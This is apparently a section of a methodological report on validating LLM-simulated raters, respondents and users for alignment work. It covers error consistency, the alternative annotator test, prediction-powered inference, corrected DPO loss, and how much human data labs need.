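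Error consistency has limits even with plenty of data. It counts only whether an answer is wrong, not which wrong answer was chosen. This doesn't matter when there are two options and only one is wrong, but on a survey question with five options, people and the simulator could choose different wrong answers and still seem consistent. The measure also combines every kind of mistake, so a simulator that copied people's weakness for long answers but not their ignorance about botulism could get a middling score. The lab should calculate it separately for each error it cares about. Even then, shared errors don't prove a shared cause. Geirhos and colleagues call them a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to be using the same strategy.

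### When a model can replace an annotator

A lab without reference labels can at least test whether a simulated rater is as good a guide to human opinion as another person would be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for this:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the model.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the others.
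3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. A statistical test shows whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus ε, an allowance for the model being cheaper.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person, with an adjustment for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

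Suppose that on 100 items the model does at least as well as one annotator on 88, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 80. Without an allowance, the model's eight-point lead could easily be chance (p = 0.08). With an allowance of ε = 0.1, the model wins comfortably. The result therefore depends on ε, and with enough items, a model slightly worse than the annotator can also win.

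Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of them. Showing the model examples generally helped, while asking it to reason step by step did not give a similar benefit. The models are now old, so a current one would probably pass more often.

The test scores a model by its agreement with other people, so it cannot identify a corrected simulator. If the remaining raters all choose the dangerous answer about honey, a model that chooses the safe one scores lower than a rater who made the same mistake as the others. Calderon and colleagues use the annotators' collective view because verified labels are usually unavailable, but they also offer a variant that compares the model with a single expert, which a lab could use to test whether a simulator corrects human errors.

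Passing the test does not show that a simulator is faithful in every respect. A model that always predicted the majority view would often score higher than real individuals, who sometimes hold minority views, even though its labels would contain none of their disagreement. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modification for subjective tasks where minority opinions matter.

### Why resemblance is not enough

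Tests like these show that a simulator resembles people on the tested items. Labs and researchers then tend to trust it on other items. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that this is unsafe when the goal is a reliable estimate of human behaviour. Even a simulator that is right on average and on nearly every individual item can give the wrong answer to the question it was used to study.

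Suppose people approve of 60% of short answers and 60% of long ones, while a simulated rater approves of 55% of the short answers and 65% of the long ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the simulated rater's overall approval rate matches people's, and its labels could differ from theirs on as few as 5% of answers. But it favors long answers by ten percentage points, a preference people don't have.

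Simulated labels can be mostly accurate and still bias an estimate if the simulator's errors are related to the feature under study. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which simulated labels were 90% accurate, yet the estimate based on them was off by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only about 40% of the time.

In a comparison with 156 published studies, simulated participants reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A lab that checked only the effects people do show would have missed these extra effects.

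Hullman and colleagues draw on earlier work in econometrics to set out two conditions for safely replacing people outright with a model. The model must not have trained on the test items or similar ones, and its errors must leave the quantity of interest unchanged. The second condition is nearly impossible to establish without the human data that the lab hoped to avoid collecting. This objection applies to final estimates, and they still see a use for simulations in exploratory work, such as finding a confusing question before a survey goes out.

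### Correcting an average with a few human answers

Instead of assuming that a simulator is accurate, a lab can measure its error on a small sample and subtract it. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. The lab runs the simulator on a large sample, and collects human answers for a smaller set of matched items that the simulator also answers. Then:

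corrected estimate = H − λ × (S_matched − S_large)

H is the human average on the matched items, and S_matched and S_large are the simulated averages on the two sets. The weight given to the simulator is λ, which is usually between 0 and 1.

Suppose a simulated rater approves of 70% of an assistant's answers in a large sample. On 500 matched answers it approves of 68%, while people approve of 60%. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is:

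60% − (68% − 70%) = 62%

The simulator scored the matched answers eight points too high, so the lab subtracts eight points from the 70%. The result is valid only if the matched answers were drawn at random from the same pool as the rest and the simulator was not trained on their labels.

The correction removes simulator artefacts but keeps human errors. The 62% estimates how many answers people would approve of, rightly or by mistake, which is what a lab needs to forecast users' reactions. A lab measuring the quality of the assistant's answers needs a different estimate. If experts checked the same 500 answers and found that only 45% deserved approval, the lab could use 45% in place of the 60% and get 47%.

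#### How much the simulator adds

How much precision the simulator adds depends on how well it predicts individual answers. The 500 human answers alone have a standard error of 2.2 points. If the simulator and people disagree on 30% of the matched answers, using λ = 1 raises the standard error to 2.4 points, even with unlimited simulated answers. The best value of λ in this case is about 0.38, which gives an estimate of 60.8% with a standard error of 2.0 points, about as precise as asking 570 people without the simulator.

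In practice, the gains from adding simulated answers have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. A lab might reasonably conclude that simulating answers isn't worth the extra work unless each human answer is very expensive.

### Spending a limited human budget

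A lab can also use human answers to improve the simulator through fine-tuning, so it has to divide a limited number of answers between the two uses. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues tested this in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2026, first released in 2025), using American surveys about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They used small models and GPT-4o mini to compare four ways of simulating respondents.

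| | Average error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| No language model (the previous day's food diary or random answers) | 24% |
| Simulated respondents, uncorrected | 35–86% |
| Corrected with 100 human answers, λ = 1 | 7–19% |
| Corrected with 100 human answers, best λ | 3–5% |

Without correction, all four methods did worse on average than using no language model. With the best λ, the simulations made the estimates slightly more precise than the 100 human answers alone, by up to 14% in effective sample size. With λ fixed at 1, they made the estimates less precise.

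Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction to estimate how much energy people get from food each day. The estimate was most accurate when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. They therefore advise against the common practice of using all the human answers for fine-tuning.

If the lab wants a good simulator rather than one good average, they recommend fine-tuning on the available human answers instead, because the correction adjusts the average but leaves each simulated answer unchanged. Alignment work more often needs a good simulator, since a simulated rater has to label individual pairs and a simulated user has to write individual messages. The lab still needs to hold back some human answers to tell whether the fine-tuning worked.

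An overall correction can also worsen the estimate for a particular group. In the diet survey, it reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

#### Starting from 74 people

*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested what a lab can learn from a very small pilot. The data came from a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. The researchers gave their simulators the answers of 74 people and had them predict the answers of the other 1,392.

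The study measured three kinds of fidelity. Structural fidelity is whether traits, such as trust in intuition, are related to beliefs in the same way in the simulated answers as in the real ones. Marginal fidelity is whether the overall distribution of answers matches. Individual fidelity is whether each simulated person resembles the real one. The best simulator, a fine-tuned version of the small model Qwen3-8B, scored 0.85 out of 1 on structural fidelity, but its predictions of how well each person tells true claims from false ones correlated at only 0.37 with people's real scores.

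The same simulator's structural score was only 0.40 among conservatives. The size of the drop is uncertain, because there were just 215 conservatives and the plausible range runs from 0.00 to 0.65. The drop is still a good reason to check groups separately, since a lab that looked only at the 0.85 would have seen no problem.

Choi and colleagues also found that prediction-powered inference does not always help. People's average rating of the false claims was 2.04 on a four-point scale. The correction improved the worst prompted simulator, moving its average from 1.77 to 2.12, but made another less accurate by moving it from 2.01 to 2.12. All the prompted simulators ended up at 2.11 or 2.12, presumably because the corrected figures mostly followed the average of the 74 people in the pilot, and a pilot that small can be less accurate than a good simulator.

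The correction failed completely for the fine-tuned simulators because they had trained on the same 74 people's answers and could largely reproduce them from memory. If a simulator reproduces those answers perfectly, there is no measured error to subtract, however wrong the simulator is about everyone else.

### Correcting labels before training on them

A lab that trains an assistant needs to correct a large set of preference labels, not a single average. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the idea behind prediction-powered inference to the training loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

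corrected loss = L_AI(all pairs) − [L_AI(matched pairs) − L_human(matched pairs)]

L_AI is the average loss with the AI's labels, and L_human is the average loss with people's labels. Suppose an LLM judge picks the more flattering answer 80% of the time, and people pick it 50% of the time on the matched pairs. If the pairs are otherwise alike, the corrected loss has the same effect as training on labels that favour the more flattering answer 50% of the time. When the matched answers came from a different model than the rest, the method also reweights them to correct for this.

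To test the method, the researchers randomly reversed 40% of the labels in human preference data to simulate a poor AI judge. They then restored the human label on a fifth of the pairs. The table shows the trained models' win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

| Training | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 47.8% | 44.0% |
| Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | 65.0% | 55.3% |
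| Corrected DPO on the mixed labels | 78.8% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary DPO on human labels only | 80.4% | 68.0% |

The correction recovered nearly all of the benefit of a full set of human labels. But random flips favour neither answer, so this tests the correction on noise, not on the systematic bias the paper's title refers to. The researchers also did not report how well a model would do if trained only on the fifth of the pairs with human labels, which is the obvious cheap alternative.

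In a more realistic test, a small Qwen model served as the AI judge and a larger one stood in for the human rater. They agreed on 62% of pairs. Correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% for training entirely on the larger model's labels. However, the larger model also judged the results. The dialogue experiments combined either real human labels with simulated AI errors or real AI errors with simulated human labels. A lab would want to see the method work with real human labels and real AI labels together.

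In theory, the part of the error that comes from having few human labels is proportional to √(ν / n), where ν is how often the AI and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. If a better judge cut disagreement from 40% to 10%, a lab would need only a quarter as many human labels to keep this part of the error the same.

As with the approval rate, the target depends on who supplies the matched labels. If ordinary raters label the honey question, the correction will teach the assistant to prefer the dangerous answer, even if the LLM judge preferred the safe one.

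#### Correcting individual answers

Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, correct individual simulated answers. They ask the simulator the same question several times and train a separate small model to predict the person's real answer from all the replies, because the spread of the replies can contain information that their average loses. Compared with the uncorrected simulator, the method reduced the error in individual predictions by 24% and 27% on two surveys and by up to 71% on a set of school test questions. It needs human answers to train on, so the lab should again keep some people out of the training data for the final check.

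### A validation plan for each job

Before paying for human data, a lab can run some cheap checks on its simulator. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had models rate how harmful various claims were, answering as men, as women and as an average person. The average person's rating should fall between the men's and the women's. When they required this for 80% of claims, only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed. They also expected the men's and women's ratings to differ on abortion but not on whether a circle is round, and none of the nine models met both expectations. Failing such checks is a good reason to stop, but passing them would prove little because a model that consistently caricatures men and women could also pass.

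The lab's main checks depend on the job.

| Job | What to measure | Human data needed | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful simulated rater | Error consistency, and the size of each known bias | Several ordinary raters per pair, some answering twice, plus reference labels | Its errors fall on different pairs from people's, or its biases are much stronger |
| Corrected simulated rater | Accuracy where people err, and agreement with people elsewhere | Reference labels and ordinary labels for the same pairs | The error remains, or a real preference has disappeared |
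| Simulated respondent | Averages, spread, links between answers, and results for each group | A random sample of the target population, answering new questions | The average is right but the spread or a group's answers are wrong |
| Simulated user in training | What users know, leave out and believe, and when they give up | Real conversations kept out of training, and a human trial of the assistant | The assistant improves with simulated users but not with people |
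| Simulated user in a safety test | How often users disclose a problem, believe bad advice or resist it | Expert review, and real cases where people have agreed to share them | Users are all too alert, too open or too alike |
| Simulated judge in an oversight test | Which arguments lead to wrong verdicts | Human judges on some of the same cases | Oversight methods rank differently with people |

To validate a simulated rater meant to reproduce human errors, a lab can have human raters answer the same questions twice and measure how often they agree with themselves. *PRISM-X* used this self-consistency as the ceiling for its simulated rankings. For a simulated user that helps train an assistant, the most important test is a trial of the assistant with people, because a simulator can write realistic messages and still produce an assistant that people don't prefer.

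The corrected rater is the hardest to validate because it can correct a bias too little or too much. A lab that wants to remove the bias towards length should include pairs in which the longer answer is padded, pairs in which it is longer because it is better, and pairs in which length is a matter of taste. The simulator should match the reference labels on the first two kinds and ordinary people's choices on the third. If the lab tested it only on padded answers, a simulator that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score.

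#### How many items to collect

The number of items a lab needs depends on the smallest bias that would do harm. Suppose again that the simulator and people disagree on 30% of items. With 500 matched items, the standard error of the difference between their approval rates is about 2.4 points, so an artefact of eight points would stand out, but one of three points could be chance. Optimisation can turn a three-point shift in labels into a large change in an assistant's behaviour, as in the example of the stressed raters. Detecting a three-point artefact with 80% probability would take about 2,600 matched items. The lab would need that many for each bias it wanted to rule out, though the same item can test for several biases.

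#### After a model update

A change to the simulator's model, prompt or sampling settings can alter its errors, so the lab should repeat the checks after every such change. Repeating them takes little work because the human labels remain valid and only the simulator has to answer again. The lab should keep the test items out of its prompts and training data, and replace some of them regularly in case they leak. If another company supplies the model and can update it without notice, the lab should also run the checks on a schedule.

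Changes to the assistant are more expensive to handle. If a new assistant writes longer or more persuasive answers, the stored items no longer represent what the simulator has to judge, so the lab needs fresh human labels for the new answers. The same applies during reinforcement learning, which moves the assistant towards whatever the simulated rater overrates. A lab could therefore collect a few hundred human labels at several points in a training run, and stop the run if the simulator's judgments begin to diverge from them.

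Simulated respondents need new human data when the topic changes or public opinion shifts. Safety tests need it when a new kind of user or harm appears. Oversight tests need it when either side of the debate uses a stronger model, because an argument that once failed to persuade people may now succeed.

#### What labs have disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published parts of such checks. OpenAI supports GPT-4o's stereotype ratings by citing their consistency with human ratings. That is the right measure if GPT-4o's ratings are meant to predict what people would find harmful, but it would not reveal a stereotype that both people and GPT-4o overlook. OpenAI's comparison of simulated conversations with online testing is a stronger check on simulated users because online testing involves real users.

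To run a more conclusive manipulation test than Anthropic's, a lab could try some of the same persuasive messages on consenting people, about a harmless topic. It could then measure how far the simulated targets' changes of mind differ from those of the real people.

For simulated raters, a system card could include three numbers from a shared set of items: how often people were wrong, how often the simulator was wrong, and how often both were wrong on the same item. Outsiders could then calculate the error consistency.
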